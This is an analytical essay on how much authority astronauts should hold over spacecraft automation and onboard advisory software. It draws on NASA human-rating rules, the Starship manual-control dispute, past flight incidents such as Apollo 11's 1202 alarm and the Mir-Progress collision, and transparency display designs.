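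Suppose a gas tank vents only when two relays in a row are closed, one by an "arm" button and the other by a "vent" button. If an astronaut knocks one button, nothing happens. But if the arm relay has already stuck closed, an accidental press of "vent" empties the tank, so the two-step command meets the first requirement and fails the second. A third relay with its own button would solve the problem. With $n$ independent barriers, $f$ of them failed and $s$ removed by accident, the function stays blocked as long as

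$$n > f + s$$

In this illustration, protecting against one failure and one slip therefore takes three barriers. NASA does not prescribe a number here, and a design could instead detect the stuck relay and cut the power. The barriers must also be independent. NASA gives the example of backup systems that all draw power through one conduit, so a single cut disables them all.

Inhibits protect against slips much better than against mistaken beliefs. An astronaut who trusts a false diagnosis will deliberately arm the vent and then fire it, in the correct order. NASA defines human error as an action the person did not intend or desire, or a failure to carry out a prescribed action. Deliberately following bad advice does not fit either part of that definition very well.

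A decision-support tool could also weaken the barriers by preparing both commands and sending them when the astronaut taps once. To keep the protection, the tool would have to let the astronaut perform each step separately, preferably with a different check before each.

### Displays and machine-learned advice

The standard does not mention machine learning. NASA copied the requirements unchanged from the 2017 document, so the technical chapter of that document does not cover it either. Neither text sets a minimum accuracy for advice, regulates the data used to train a model, or requires the software to show a confidence level.

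A more general rule may still apply. NASA calls software *critical* if its behaviour could lead to a catastrophic event or an abort. It accepts that for complex software it is "very difficult to definitively prove the absence of hazardous behavior", so the ship must have a way to limit the harm. Hazardous behaviour includes wrong outputs, which on a plain reading covers an assistant whose false diagnosis could lead a crew to shut off a good oxygen supply. Because people may often miss wrong advice, a programme would seem to have a weak case for arguing that an assistant is not critical since a person always decides whether to act on its advice.

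The monitoring rules require that the crew be able to tell where the ship is, what condition it is in and what it is doing. The ship must also alert them to faults in critical systems, and health data must be available to help resolve problems during the mission. These rules provide transparency about the ship, but not about the software's reasoning or the alternatives it rejected, which Wang wants a tool to show.

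NASA's human factors standard, NASA-STD-3001 Volume 2, also covers habitability and environmental health. The human-rating standard incorporates it by reference, along with a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, so designers of crew displays have to consult those documents too. NASA also lists a matrix that relates Volume 2 to human rating.

### The inspector general's findings on Starship

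SpaceX is developing a version of its Starship spacecraft to land astronauts on the Moon in NASA's Artemis programme. In March 2026, NASA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), reported that NASA and SpaceX disagreed about whether the proposed landing method met the intent of the manual-control requirement (*NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts*, IG-26-004).

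NASA tracks the disagreement as a risk, and the auditors saw "a worsening trend", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). They were concerned that without a solution by the critical design review, when design changes become expensive, automation might become the only way to land, or SpaceX might have to make late changes and lose time. They thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver, formal permission not to meet the requirement.

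Blue Origin, which is building the other Artemis lander, was not in open disagreement with NASA over manual controls, but it had not yet made key decisions about those controls.

NASA has waived the requirement before, for Crew Dragon, the SpaceX capsule that takes astronauts to the ISS. Lega Nerd's *La NASA e SpaceX litigano sui controlli manuali di Starship* (2026) reports that SpaceX first wanted to rely on touchscreens alone, while NASA wanted the crew to be able to fly the capsule more directly. They compromised on manual flight commands built into the touchscreens.

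The vehicle could have both a waiver and manual controls if the waiver covered only some phases of flight or some functions. Neither SpacePolicyOnline nor Lega Nerd gives the waiver's terms, so it is hard to tell how much of a precedent it sets.

The auditors noted that SpaceX had flown the cargo version of Dragon for years before flying people on Dragon, but Starship will not have comparable experience in the conditions of a crewed lunar mission. They recommended that NASA study the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons, and NASA agreed.

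### Flying, overriding and approving

People in this dispute use "manual control" to mean different powers. NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* describes the requirement as letting the crew override automated systems during descent. *The Mars Tax*, an opinion piece critical of Starship in The Space Review, quotes a passage of the audit about taking manual control in all phases of flight. Both powers are easy to confuse with a third, approving what the software recommends.

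| Power | What the astronaut does | Example during a lunar descent | NASA's human-rating standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual flying | Steers directly, bypassing the guidance software | Flies the lander past a boulder | Required, with exceptions such as early ascent |
| Override | Stops or changes what the automation is doing | Cancels an automatic abort | Required unless the switch would be catastrophic |
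| Approval | Accepts or refuses a recommendation | Accepts a new landing site that the software proposes | Not required |

A lander can give its crew some of these powers without the others. A Starship with an abort button and a screen that proposes landing sites would let its crew override the automation and approve its suggestions, but not fly the vehicle. If the crew could also mark any point on the terrain as the landing site, they would no longer be limited to the software's suggestions, but the guidance software would still steer. That design would not meet NASA's minimum, but in a dispute over the requirement's intent, an engineer could reasonably argue that it serves the same purpose.

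The usefulness of an override also depends on what the crew can do next. An astronaut who switches off the guidance 200 metres above the Moon and has no manual controls can only abort, and the abort probably relies on much of the same software. The standard has exceptions, so "all phases of flight" slightly overstates its scope, but none of them applies to a powered descent to the Moon.

### The case for each side

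NASA's position follows from its reasoning about dissimilar backups. Several computers running the same landing software may all misjudge the same unexpected slope. A pilot uses different information and a different method, and so is less likely to err at the same time as the computers. The auditors also pointed to Apollo, whose crews used manual control as a backup in all six landings. ArcaMax quotes them as calling manual control part of "an essential crew survival strategy".

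The landing site strengthens the argument. Slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees, while NASA requires landers to tilt no more than 8 degrees, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026). Starship is 171 feet tall and could tip over. NASA cannot rescue a crew from the surface, so a bad landing may be as irreversible as any action in spaceflight.

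SpaceX is building redundant mechanisms into the elevator that takes Starship's crew down to the surface. NASA's programme also wants another way back into the cabin in case the whole elevator gets stuck. As with the manual controls, SpaceX is trying to make one method very reliable, while NASA wants a second method that does not depend on the first.

Press accounts of the audit report SpaceX's preference for automation but not its reasons, so its case has to be reconstructed. NASA's rules allow automation where a person would be too slow or could add nothing, as in early ascent, and SpaceX could argue that the same is true of parts of a lunar landing. It could also point out that manual controls help only a crew that has practised with them. The Space Review cites a 2025 warning from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that Starship's delays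 could leave astronauts without enough time or facilities to train on the lander's controls. Bainbridge's argument about fading skill also supports this point, since the crew would take over only when the landing was already going wrong.

SpaceX also has a growing record of automated landings. In November 2026 it caught a Starship returning from orbit for the first time (Greenwood, 2026, *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*). The spacecraft slowed itself, turned upright and descended between the arms of its launch tower. The booster from the same flight lost engine power too early, and its guidance system diverted it away from the tower towards the sea. Both events suggest capable automation. But the catch only slightly weakens the auditors' point about flight experience, because the spacecraft returned to a tower SpaceX had built for it, while a lunar crew will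 land on rough ground with no prepared landing pad.

Whether manual controls make landing safer depends on how often pilots would save a failing landing and how often they would crash a good one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the automatic landing fails fatally once in 200 attempts and that a pilot with manual controls would save half of those. The controls then prevent one loss in 400 landings. If pilots also take over unnecessarily and crash more than about one landing in 400, the controls make the mission more dangerous. A simulator study could estimate both rates, but only for the faults its designers thought to include.

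Overall risk estimates do not show how much a pilot would raise or lower the risk. NASA's limit on the risk of losing a crew during lunar operations is 1 in 40, and current estimates put Starship within it, according to New Space Economy. NASA warns in its standard that such calculated values are not enough to establish that a system is safe.

On the available evidence, NASA has the better case for keeping the requirement until SpaceX can show that manual control would do more harm than good. Starship has never landed on the Moon, the terrain is difficult, and a second method of control protects against failures that nobody has predicted. This is a judgement about who should have to supply the proof, and it would change if simulator trials showed that trained crews usually made the landing worse.

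### Since the audit

The accounts published after the audit do not report a settlement or a waiver. New Space Economy, citing the audit report, says the critical design review had moved to August 2026, but NASA has since changed the missions and the contracts. NASA does not mention manual control in a later announcement about the revised lander designs. It has not assigned either company to a particular lunar landing and will choose the first lander based on which is ready.

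SpaceX has added two demonstrations of its crew cabin, and Blue Origin has added tests with people in the loop. This work could help with the question of manual control. Each company must also complete an uncrewed demonstration mission, and NASA will certify the landers before astronauts land in them.

NASA will learn less about the crew's side of the controls from the planned flights. Artemis III, due in 2027, will test docking in Earth orbit, but the astronauts will not enter Starship, according to jatan.space's *Artemis III, test like you won’t fly?*. The uncrewed demonstration can test only the automation and any commands from the ground. Unless NASA adds another flight, astronauts may first use Starship's manual controls in space, if it has them, on the mission that lands on the Moon.

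## What past flights show about crew and automatic control

The incidents below, from 1965 to 2018, show what crews and controllers did when an automatic system shut something down, raised an alarm or left them to fly by hand. In three, people's judgement may have prevented a harmful or irreversible step. In one, human control ended in a collision, and in another an automatic system had to act before anyone could. None involved software that recommended a diagnosis, so they are better evidence about authority than about transparency, although the outcome of several depended on what people could see.

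### Gemini 6A: staying in the capsule

On 12 December 1965, Walter Schirra and Thomas Stafford were in their Gemini capsule on top of a Titan rocket when the rocket's engines ignited and shut off after 1.2 seconds. According to NASA, the onboard mission clock had started, although the rocket had not lifted off. If the rocket had risen even slightly before losing thrust, it would have fallen back onto the pad, still full of propellant. Gemini had ejection seats for that emergency, and Schirra, the commander, had the authority to fire them.

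He had a second or two to decide whether to eject. The running clock pointed to a liftoff, but he felt no movement, the attitude needles were still, and the engine noise had risen and then stopped. He did not eject. Ejecting would have risked injuring both men and damaged the capsule too badly for an early second attempt. They launched successfully three days later.

NASA has given two causes for the shutdown. In the caption to *Liftoff* (1965), a photograph of the attempt, it blamed an umbilical plug that released wrongly. It later blamed a dust cap left in the engine compartment. According to Spaceflight Histories, a history website, the plug fell out too early and triggered the shutdown, but the dust cap was also obstructing one engine and would have caused an automatic abort before liftoff anyway. The shutdown was therefore triggered by a false signal, although the rocket did have a fault.

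Staying put was risky, though it may seem cautious in hindsight. In the approval model, wrongly refusing to eject could have killed both crew members, so $M$ was at least as large as $W$. Schirra's decision was good because several signs indicated that the rocket had not moved, and only the clock suggested that it had.

### STS-51-F: one switch, changed three times

The space shuttle Challenger lost one of its three main engines on the way to orbit on 29 July 1985, during mission STS-51-F. According to NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), each engine had two sensors, thin platinum wires whose electrical resistance rose with the temperature of the fuel pump. If the temperature passed a "redline", a computer called the engine controller shut the engine down before it could explode. The controller could also discard a reading so extreme that the wire had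 probably broken.

On STS 51-F, one sensor on the centre engine failed 3 minutes and 31 seconds into the flight, and the controller discarded its reading. The second sensor's reading then drifted above the redline, but not far enough to look like a broken wire, so the controller shut the engine down at 5 minutes and 43 seconds. NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* confirms the shutdown time. Engineers later concluded that the engine had probably been healthy, because its discharge pressures were normal and an oxidizer valve that should have moved if the pump were hot had not.

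Mission Control told the crew to select "abort to orbit", which meant continuing to a lower orbit than planned. Commander Gordon Fullerton turned a dial and pressed a button, and the shuttle began dumping fuel to reduce its weight. The analysis, decision, radio call and action took 25 seconds in total.

The harder decision was about the shutdown limits on the other two engines. The system had automatically disabled those limits after the first shutdown so that another false reading couldn't stop a second engine. At seven minutes the shuttle could reach Europe on one engine, so Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for the engines, had the crew enable the limits again. Just after eight minutes, the shuttle passed the point where it could lose another engine and still drop its external tank safely. Five seconds later, one sensor on a second engine failed, and the other sensor on that engine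 began to climb towards the shutdown limit.

The controller took one reading a second and needed three in a row above the limit, so it could have shut down an engine within seconds. Howard called for the crew to disable the limits. The flight director relayed the call, an astronaut in Mission Control radioed it up, and the crew complied. Both engines ran until the planned cutoff.

A small calculation shows why the same switch needed different settings. Let $p$ be the chance that a high temperature is real, $S$ the loss from shutting the engine down, and $E$ the loss if an engine that really is overheating explodes. When a reading passes the redline, enabled limits lead to a loss of $S$, while disabled limits lead to an average loss of $pE$. Disabling them is better when

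$$p < \frac{S}{E}$$

Suppose $E = 100$. While the shuttle can land in Europe on one engine, $S$ might be 10, so the limits should stay on if the chance of real overheating is at least 10%. Once a second shutdown has worse consequences, $S$ might be 60, and someone who estimates that chance at 30% should turn the limits off. These numbers are invented, but they show how the right decision could change within about a minute even if the evidence about the engine stays the same.

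Howard had good reason to think $p$ was low. Three of the six sensors had failed, sensors of that type had failed on earlier flights, and the engine's other readings looked good. She also considered where the shuttle was in its climb, which was not part of the controller's rule.

Her call was sensible on the available evidence, but nobody can say what it prevented. Popular accounts credit her with saving the shuttle, but Tom Holloway, who led the flight directors' office, said it was very difficult to know whether the sensor would have shut the engine down. Brian Perry, the controller who chose the abort mode, said that after seven minutes the shuttle could have reached land even if a second engine had failed, and that the problem was where the tank would come down.

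### Apollo 11: carrying on without a diagnosis

Apollo 11's lunar module landed on 20 July 1969, about 12 and a half minutes after its descent engine lit. The software needed the crew's permission before ignition, and it could not use measurements from the landing radar until the crew and the ground approved them. About five minutes into the descent, while the crew was checking those measurements, the computer issued alarm 1202.

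Eyles (2004), one of the programmers of the landing software, explains the alarm in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*. It meant that the computer had more work than it had time for. Every two seconds the computer started a long job that updated the ship's position, steering and displays, which at this stage left about 13% of its time to spare. An electrical mismatch in the interface with another radar used up about that much by sending meaningless signals about where the antenna was pointing. Buzz Aldrin then called up a display of the difference between the radar's altitude and the computer's, which cut the spare time to 10% or less. Unfinished copies of the main job accumulated until there was no working memory for a new one.

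The computer then restarted, resumed the latest copy of the main job, and dropped less important work, including Aldrin's display. Aldrin correctly noticed that the alarm seemed to come when that display was on. The display let the crew check the radar, but it had also pushed the computer into overload.

Half a minute passed between the alarm and the "go" from Houston. Steve Bales, a 26-year-old guidance officer, had to make the decision. He had recently helped review the alarms, and the review concluded that the landing could continue after a 1202 unless the alarm came too often or the ship left its planned path. Two specialists supporting him agreed. The flight director, Gene Kranz, told the journalist Jim Clash that his team had misjudged these alarms in a simulation on its last day of training, and that he sent them back to study what the alarms meant. Preparation may have mattered more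 than instinct, since Eyles (1989) remembers that his own mind "screamed for an abort".

Bales did not know why the computer was overloaded, and Houston got an explanation only the next morning, less than an hour before the crew was due to leave the Moon. But Bales could still judge whether the ship could be guided safely. According to *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (Adler, 1998), controllers could rely on the restarts because MIT, which wrote the software, had tested them extensively. The ship was also behaving correctly. Soon after the second alarm, the engine throttled down exactly on time, which was a sensitive indicator that guidance was working.

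The two programmers disagree about the original fault. Adler, writing from memory, blames how the crew had set the radar switches. Eyles, in a later and more detailed analysis, says those settings should have been harmless. He traces the trouble to a document that required two electrical signals to have the same frequency but did not require them to be in phase. Engineers had found the mismatch during ground tests for an earlier flight but never corrected it.

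Three more alarms came within 40 seconds as the module neared the surface. The software was now doing extra work to let the crew move the landing point, so restarting no longer freed enough time. Neil Armstrong said afterwards that the alarms had kept his attention inside the cabin when he would normally have been studying the landing site. He still noticed that they were heading for the rocks around a large crater. At 650 feet he took over attitude control, which also reduced the computer's workload, and flew past the rocks. In the final phase he tilted the module with a joystick and set the rate of descent with a switch, but the computer still controlled the engine's thrust, a role that accounts of his "manual" landing tend to leave out.

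Continuing also gave the crew more time to learn. An abort would have ended the landing attempt for good, but after a "go" the crew could still abort if the computer got worse. That option became less valuable as the module descended, because there was less height left in which to abort. At Mars, with a one-way delay of 22 minutes, the module would have landed or crashed before the first alarm reached Earth.

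### Progress and Mir: flying by a television picture

The pilot had far more time than Schirra in the case where human control failed. On 25 June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, commander of the Russian space station Mir, was flying an uncrewed Progress supply ship towards the station by remote control, watching the view from the ship's camera on a screen. Progress ships normally docked automatically using a radar system called Kurs, but Kurs came from Ukraine and had become expensive. Russian ground controllers therefore wanted to know whether TORU, the manual backup, could take over from several kilometres away.

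Their first attempt, in March, had nearly ended in a collision when the picture failed. They suspected that the Kurs radar might have interfered with it, so they switched the radar off for the second attempt. According to *Collision in Space*, a human-factors paper from a NASA laboratory, this left the commander without measurements of distance and speed. A hand-held laser could not replace them because the Progress was not visible through Mir's windows at the right times. Switching off the radar to prevent one failure had made another more likely. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision*, a short safety lesson, stresses the need to analyse how a new system can fail.

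Tsibliyev had to judge speed from how quickly a dim image of Mir grew on the screen, against moving clouds. The paper estimates that even with a good view he could not have detected a change in speed smaller than 5%. He took control when the Progress was 6 km away and already closing at about 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5. He flew it for roughly 16 minutes. When he realised it was coming in too fast, it was about 250 metres away and a minute from impact. He braked and steered sideways, but the ship hit Mir at about 3 metres per second and punctured the Spektr module.

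Ryumin (1997), in *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR (Flight Readiness Review)*, put most of the blame on the commander, Tsibliyev. Ryumin was speaking for RSC Energia, the company with lead responsibility for Mir. He said Tsibliyev had started braking late, had failed to cancel the ship's sideways motion, and had continued the approach from 400 metres when he should have put safety first. He also admitted that people on the ground had relied too much on favourable simulations and had agreed to leave the flight engineer out of the operation. Another official committee had not yet finished its review.

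Tsibliyev blamed a lack of money for the station's condition. According to The Independent, he claimed that he used manual control only because the monitors for automatic docking were faulty. That conflicts with the other accounts, in which ground controllers had planned a manual test.

There is stronger evidence that the test caused the crash than that the pilot did. When cosmonauts tried a similar approach in a simulator after the crash, some missed the docking target and others hit the station. The only one who braked successfully had partly ignored the instructions. According to the paper, many of these simulations made the Progress harder to control than it really was. Even so, Tsibliyev was working under poor conditions. He had last trained on the TORU simulator four months earlier, had taken only two days of rest since, and had reported sleeping badly. His pay also depended on completing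 planned tasks.

His final manoeuvre may have made the collision worse or even caused it. In later simulations, many alternatives would have avoided the station, including not manoeuvring at all. A person who takes over late can therefore do harm even after correctly noticing that something is wrong.

The same crew responded well once they had direct evidence. Flight engineer Aleksandr Lazutkin had seen the impact through a window, so they knew which module was leaking. They had an estimated 28 minutes before they would have to leave the station, and in about 11 they cut the cables running through the module's hatch and closed it. The collision had also set Mir spinning and knocked out its instruments. According to NASA, the American crew member, Michael Foale, estimated the rate of spin by holding his thumb against the stars. Ground controllers then used his estimate to fire Mir's engines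 and stop the spin.

### Soyuz MS-10: an abort with no time for approval

On 11 October 2018, Alexey Ovchinin and Nick Hague launched towards the ISS on a Soyuz rocket with four side boosters. These should separate about two minutes after launch, when a sensor on each booster opens a valve and the escaping gas pushes the booster's top away from the core. Workers had bent one of the sensors by 6° during assembly, according to the Russian commission's findings, summarised by ESA (2018). The valve did not open in time, and the booster hit the core and ruptured its tank.

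The flight computer detected that the rocket had tilted more than seven degrees off course. It shut down the rocket and fired motors on the fairing, the shell around the capsule, to pull the crew away. According to timings in Bergin (2018), *Soyuz MS-10 abort caused by sensor failure at booster separation*, which do not come from the commission, separation began 117.80 seconds after launch, the computer commanded the abort at 121.57 seconds, and the capsule was moving clear 0.05 seconds later. In The Space Review's *Risk, teamwork, and opportunity*, Hague says everything from the separation to the escape took a quarter of a second. The accounts disagree about how long the accident lasted, but in both the escape itself was too fast for a person to approve.

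The crew also had less reliable signs of the failure than the computer. A jolt is common when Soyuz boosters separate, so the first sign of trouble was ambiguous. Hague told TASS that the automated system had already pulled them away from the rocket when he noticed violent shaking, followed by an alarm and a warning light. The capsule then flew a steep arc back to Earth, and both men landed safely less than 20 minutes after launch.

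Engineers exercised authority over this irreversible action beforehand, when they chose the seven-degree limit and decided what the computer should do beyond it. No human had effective authority while it was happening. The abort is a good example of pre-approved safing and supports NASA's insistence on automatic launch aborts. It separated the crew from a rocket that was certainly breaking up, so there is much less doubt than in the other cases about what would have happened without the abort.

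### Flying by hand on Starliner and Artemis II

Recent crewed flights have tested manual control more directly. Boeing's Starliner capsule lost the use of five small thrusters as it approached the ISS on its first crewed flight, in June 2024. Commander Butch Wilmore flew by hand for part of the approach. Ground controllers got four of the thrusters working again, and the capsule then docked automatically. The approach tested how a crew and Mission Control could work together to handle a damaged ship near Earth. It did not test whether a crew could diagnose such a fault alone, because ground controllers could help almost without delay.

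Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon, included a planned handling test a few hours after its launch on 1 April 2026. According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* (2026), the Orion capsule would turn automatically to face the rocket's discarded upper stage and stop about 300 feet away. The crew would then take over with hand controllers, approach to about 30 feet, and make small movements to see how the capsule responded. An automated engine burn would then take Orion away. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* on the result says that the crew completed the test in about 70 minutes.

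Pilot Victor Glover found Orion's controls precise but uneven. During the test, he said roll was very slow while pitch and yaw were "very snappy", according to Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026). SpaceNews' *Artemis 2 astronauts praise performance of Orion* reports that he said after the mission that Orion had flown better than the simulator in all areas. This shows that a simulator can misrepresent how a spacecraft flies before its first crewed flight.

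Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen flew Orion in a second test on 4 April, which lasted 41 minutes and compared two thruster modes (Starlust, *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo*, 2026). Managers cancelled a third test, planned for 8 April, to make room for a propulsion test that needed the ship to hold steady, according to Starlust's *Artemis II mission update*.

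These tests showed that astronauts could manually control a normally functioning Orion close to another object. They did not include a docking, and the crew expected each handover. Nobody had to detect an automation failure, decide whether to overrule the automation, or recover from a bad approach. Controllers in Houston were also monitoring the ship (NASA, 2026, photo caption). The results have little bearing on the dispute over Starship's manual controls, which concerns a different vehicle and a landing.

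NASA's accounts of the Artemis II handling test describe astronauts using hand controllers and displays, with automated manoeuvres before and after. They do not mention AI, so they do not support claims that it flew the spacecraft or advised the crew. "Automated" does not imply a learned model, since ordinary software has flown spacecraft for decades. However, the accounts cover only one test and cannot rule out the use of AI elsewhere in the roughly ten-day mission.

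### Time, evidence and reversibility

The table compares the decisions in the five incidents. Its times are approximate and come from the accounts above.

| Incident | Time to decide | Evidence | What could not be undone | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 6A | A second or two | Running clock, but no sense of motion | Ejecting, or staying on a falling rocket | Commander |
| STS-51-F, second engine | Seconds | Rising temperature, but other readings normal | Losing a second engine, or letting it explode | Ground controllers; the crew set the switch |
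| Apollo 11, first alarm | Half a minute | Known alarm, ship still on course | Giving up the landing | Ground controllers |
| Progress and Mir | 16 minutes of flying, then about a minute | Television picture without distance or speed | The collision | Commander, in a test run by the ground |
| Soyuz MS-10 | A fraction of a second | Rocket tilted by more than seven degrees | Leaving the rocket | Flight computer |

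More time did not produce better decisions. Tsibliyev had the most time and the worst result, while Schirra needed about two seconds to decide. A person seems to need a minimum amount of time to take part at all, which the crew did not have on Soyuz. Beyond that minimum, the quality of the evidence seems to matter more than extra time.

The successful human decisions all used evidence that the automatic rule or alarm left out. Schirra could feel that the rocket was not moving, Howard could compare the suspect temperature with other readings, and Bales knew that the computer could recover from the overload. Tsibliyev, however, had no reliable way to measure speed, so TORU could not protect the station well even though it was a dissimilar backup.

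Automatic control can fail even with accurate sensors if the rule that uses their readings is wrong. Eyles describes an uncrewed test of the lunar module in January 1968 in which the software shut the engine down because its thrust was building too slowly. The thrust was low because engineers, suspecting a leak, had delayed opening a fuel valve, but nobody had told the programmers to allow more time. A second sensor would only have confirmed the low thrust, whereas someone who knew about the valve could have prevented the mistake.

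In most of these decisions, either choice risked an irreversible outcome, as in the theoretical cases where doing nothing is also irreversible. Reversibility was therefore a poor basis for settling who should decide, though it was more useful for judging how long to wait.

This suggests that an onboard assistant should show the crew an independent measurement beside each important alarm, how long they have to act, and when they will next lose an option. On STS-51-F, for example, it could have displayed the steady valve position next to the rising temperature and counted down to the last moment when one engine was enough. These inferences from the incidents are reasonable, but none of the crews involved used such a display.

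### How far case reports can be trusted

These cases are a biased sample because people remember them for their drama. Few people write about an astronaut who correctly accepts an automatic shutdown, or who overrides one needlessly but without harm. The incidents therefore cannot supply the values the approval model needs, such as how often people catch wrong advice or refuse good advice.

Three successes would be weak evidence of good crew judgement even in an unbiased sample. A crew that made the right decision only 37% of the time would still get three in a row right about once in 20 attempts ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$). The three successes here are even weaker evidence, because writers tend to choose cases that ended well.

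The outcome of the other choice is also mostly unknown. Schirra and Stafford might have ejected safely, the second shuttle engine might have kept running with its limits enabled, and Apollo 11 might have landed after a different response to the alarm. Investigators simulated the alternatives for the Mir collision, but with assumptions that changed how the ship handled.

Two of the three successes were also largely due to Mission Control. Bales and Howard had specialists around them, far more data than the crew could see, and recent practice. The team on STS-51-F had rehearsed a very similar engine failure three days before launch. These incidents are evidence for well-prepared human judgement, but they do not show that four astronauts near Mars could match it without help.

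The automation on these flights was all conventional. Its failures came from false signals, faulty interfaces or badly chosen limits, much like the false ammonia alarm on the ISS in 2015, and engineers could later trace many of them to a particular wire, document or number. A learned model could fail without a specific fault like these for engineers to find. Given the false temperature reading on STS-51-F, a language model might have written a convincing explanation of why the pump was overheating, which might have been harder for Howard to doubt than the reading alone.

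## Prototype designs: showing evidence, alternatives and consequences

A convincing but wrong explanation does the most harm when it is the only thing on the screen. Designers of onboard assistants have therefore looked for ways to show a crew the evidence for a diagnosis, the other diagnoses that fit the facts, and the likely result of acting on each. Most of this work consists of models, drawings and early prototypes, which are good evidence of what engineers can build but only weakly support the claim that crews would make better decisions with these designs.

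### What the software is doing, why, and what it expects

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts what an operator needs to know about a machine into three levels. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory, mainly for soldiers working with robots, and described it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014).

- *Level 1, what:* the machine's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
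- *Level 2, why:* its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- *Level 3, what next:* the results it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

The levels follow the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand it, and predict what will happen. Each of Endsley's levels builds on the one below, but a designer using SAT can leave one out. An astronaut with ten seconds to decide may need only the proposed action and its predicted result.

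Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to raise trust, since showing more of an unreliable tool's workings should make people trust it less. In the earlier approval model, a display that only makes people agree more often lowers both $v$ and $c$, so the crew refuses good advice less often but also catches bad advice less often.

More information also takes longer to read. Chen and colleagues cite an air traffic control study in which colours and symbols for uncertainty helped, but adding the projected flight path did not significantly improve accuracy.

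### The false alarm of 14 January 2015

On the ISS, water collects heat inside the cabin and transfers it, through heat exchangers outside the station, to ammonia, which carries it to the radiators. Ammonia is toxic, and a broken exchanger could let it into the water and then the cabin air.

*ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* (Harding, 2015) reports that the fluid level in one water loop's accumulator, a small buffer tank, appeared to jump by 15 percentage points to 55%, and the loop's pressure rose slightly. This triggered a toxic-atmosphere warning. Two seconds later, three cards in a data-handling computer failed a self-test, and controllers lost the tank reading. The crew put on breathing masks and closed themselves into the Russian segment. Controllers shut down the suspect cooling equipment and vented nitrogen into space to lower the pressure in the ammonia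 loop.

The evidence then conflicted. Cabin pressure had not risen, so controllers let the crew back in, and the crew measured no ammonia. Soon afterwards the pressure did rise, and the crew had to leave again. Controllers took the rise as confirmation of a leak, but later concluded that their own response, such as stopping the ventilation, had caused it. Nobody could measure ammonia in the empty modules because the air monitor there was unplugged.

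Controllers finally switched the computer off and on, and the tank level reading returned to normal. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) attributes the alarm to an erroneous indication from that computer. Terry Virts and Samantha Cristoforetti went in first, wearing masks, to sample the air, according to collectSPACE (2015). By NASA's times, this was about ten hours after the alarm, and they found no ammonia.

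The day after the false alarm, half of the power loads in three modules were still off, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015). Refilling the cooling loop used stored ammonia, and NASA (2015) planned to draw down the supply tank by 7% before trying a restart. A crew on the way to Mars could not replace that ammonia or the vented nitrogen.

### What to put on the screen

The three levels are general, so a designer has to turn them into specific items. The table does this for the moment just after the ISS crew left the American side for the second time. The display is imaginary, but most of the facts in it come from Harding. Some items could fit more than one level.

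| Level | Item | What the crew could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State | Ventilation off, hatch closed, suspect loop shut down |
| 1 | Options | Stay isolated; restart the computer; go in with masks and sample the air |
| 2 | Ranked hypotheses | Ammonia leak; false reading; some other cooling fault |
| 2 | Evidence for a leak | Tank level and loop pressure jumped; cabin pressure rose later |
| 2 | Evidence against | The computer failed its self-test; the crew found no ammonia |
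| 2 | Provenance | The tank reading came through the computer that failed, and dates from before the failure |
| 2 | Missing data | Present tank level; present ammonia level in the cabin |
| 2 and 3 | Confidence | Low, because a leak and a false reading both fit most of the facts |
| 3 | Predicted result | Restarting the computer should bring back the tank reading |
| 3 | Time left | How long the equipment can run with half the cooling |
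| 3 | Can the crew undo it? | Closing the hatch, yes; venting nitrogen, no |

The rise in cabin pressure needs a note beside it saying when the ventilation stopped. Otherwise, the crew would take the rise as new evidence of a leak. Software that ranks causes therefore has to include its own actions and the crew's among the possible causes of later measurements.

Confidence is hard to show well because the format affects how large a change looks. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but looks fivefold when written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. Researchers disagree about whether frequencies ("19 times in 20") help. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing bare probabilities with ranges and graphics, and providing training for extreme values. Wording also matters, because people take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss than as a gain. "An 80% chance that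 the air is clean" and "a 20% chance that the air is toxic" may lead the same crew to different decisions, even if the software recommends nothing.

Colour can show how far to rely on each source. In an experiment by Rovira and colleagues, summarised by Chen and colleagues, a planning aid marked its inputs green, yellow or red by reliability. When people were busy, their performance dropped less if they had these markings. Another research group combined five kinds of evidence about trust in a single icon. Chen and colleagues doubt that people could remember all of its combinations or tell similar ones apart.

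### One answer or several

A screen can contain most of these items and still push the crew towards one answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that explainable AI usually does this by recommending an answer and then justifying it. The explanation supports the recommendation and counts against every other option, so a person who disagrees gets no help in developing an alternative.

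He proposes *evaluative AI*, in which the person chooses a hypothesis and the software lists the evidence for and against it. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and position on the back support it, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. During the ammonia alarm, a crew could have selected "false reading" and seen the failed self-test listed as evidence for it and the rising cabin pressure as evidence against it.

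The proposal rests partly on studies of how experts think. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on one idea did badly and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If astronauts reason the same way, the most useful control on the display may be the one that shows evidence against their first guess.

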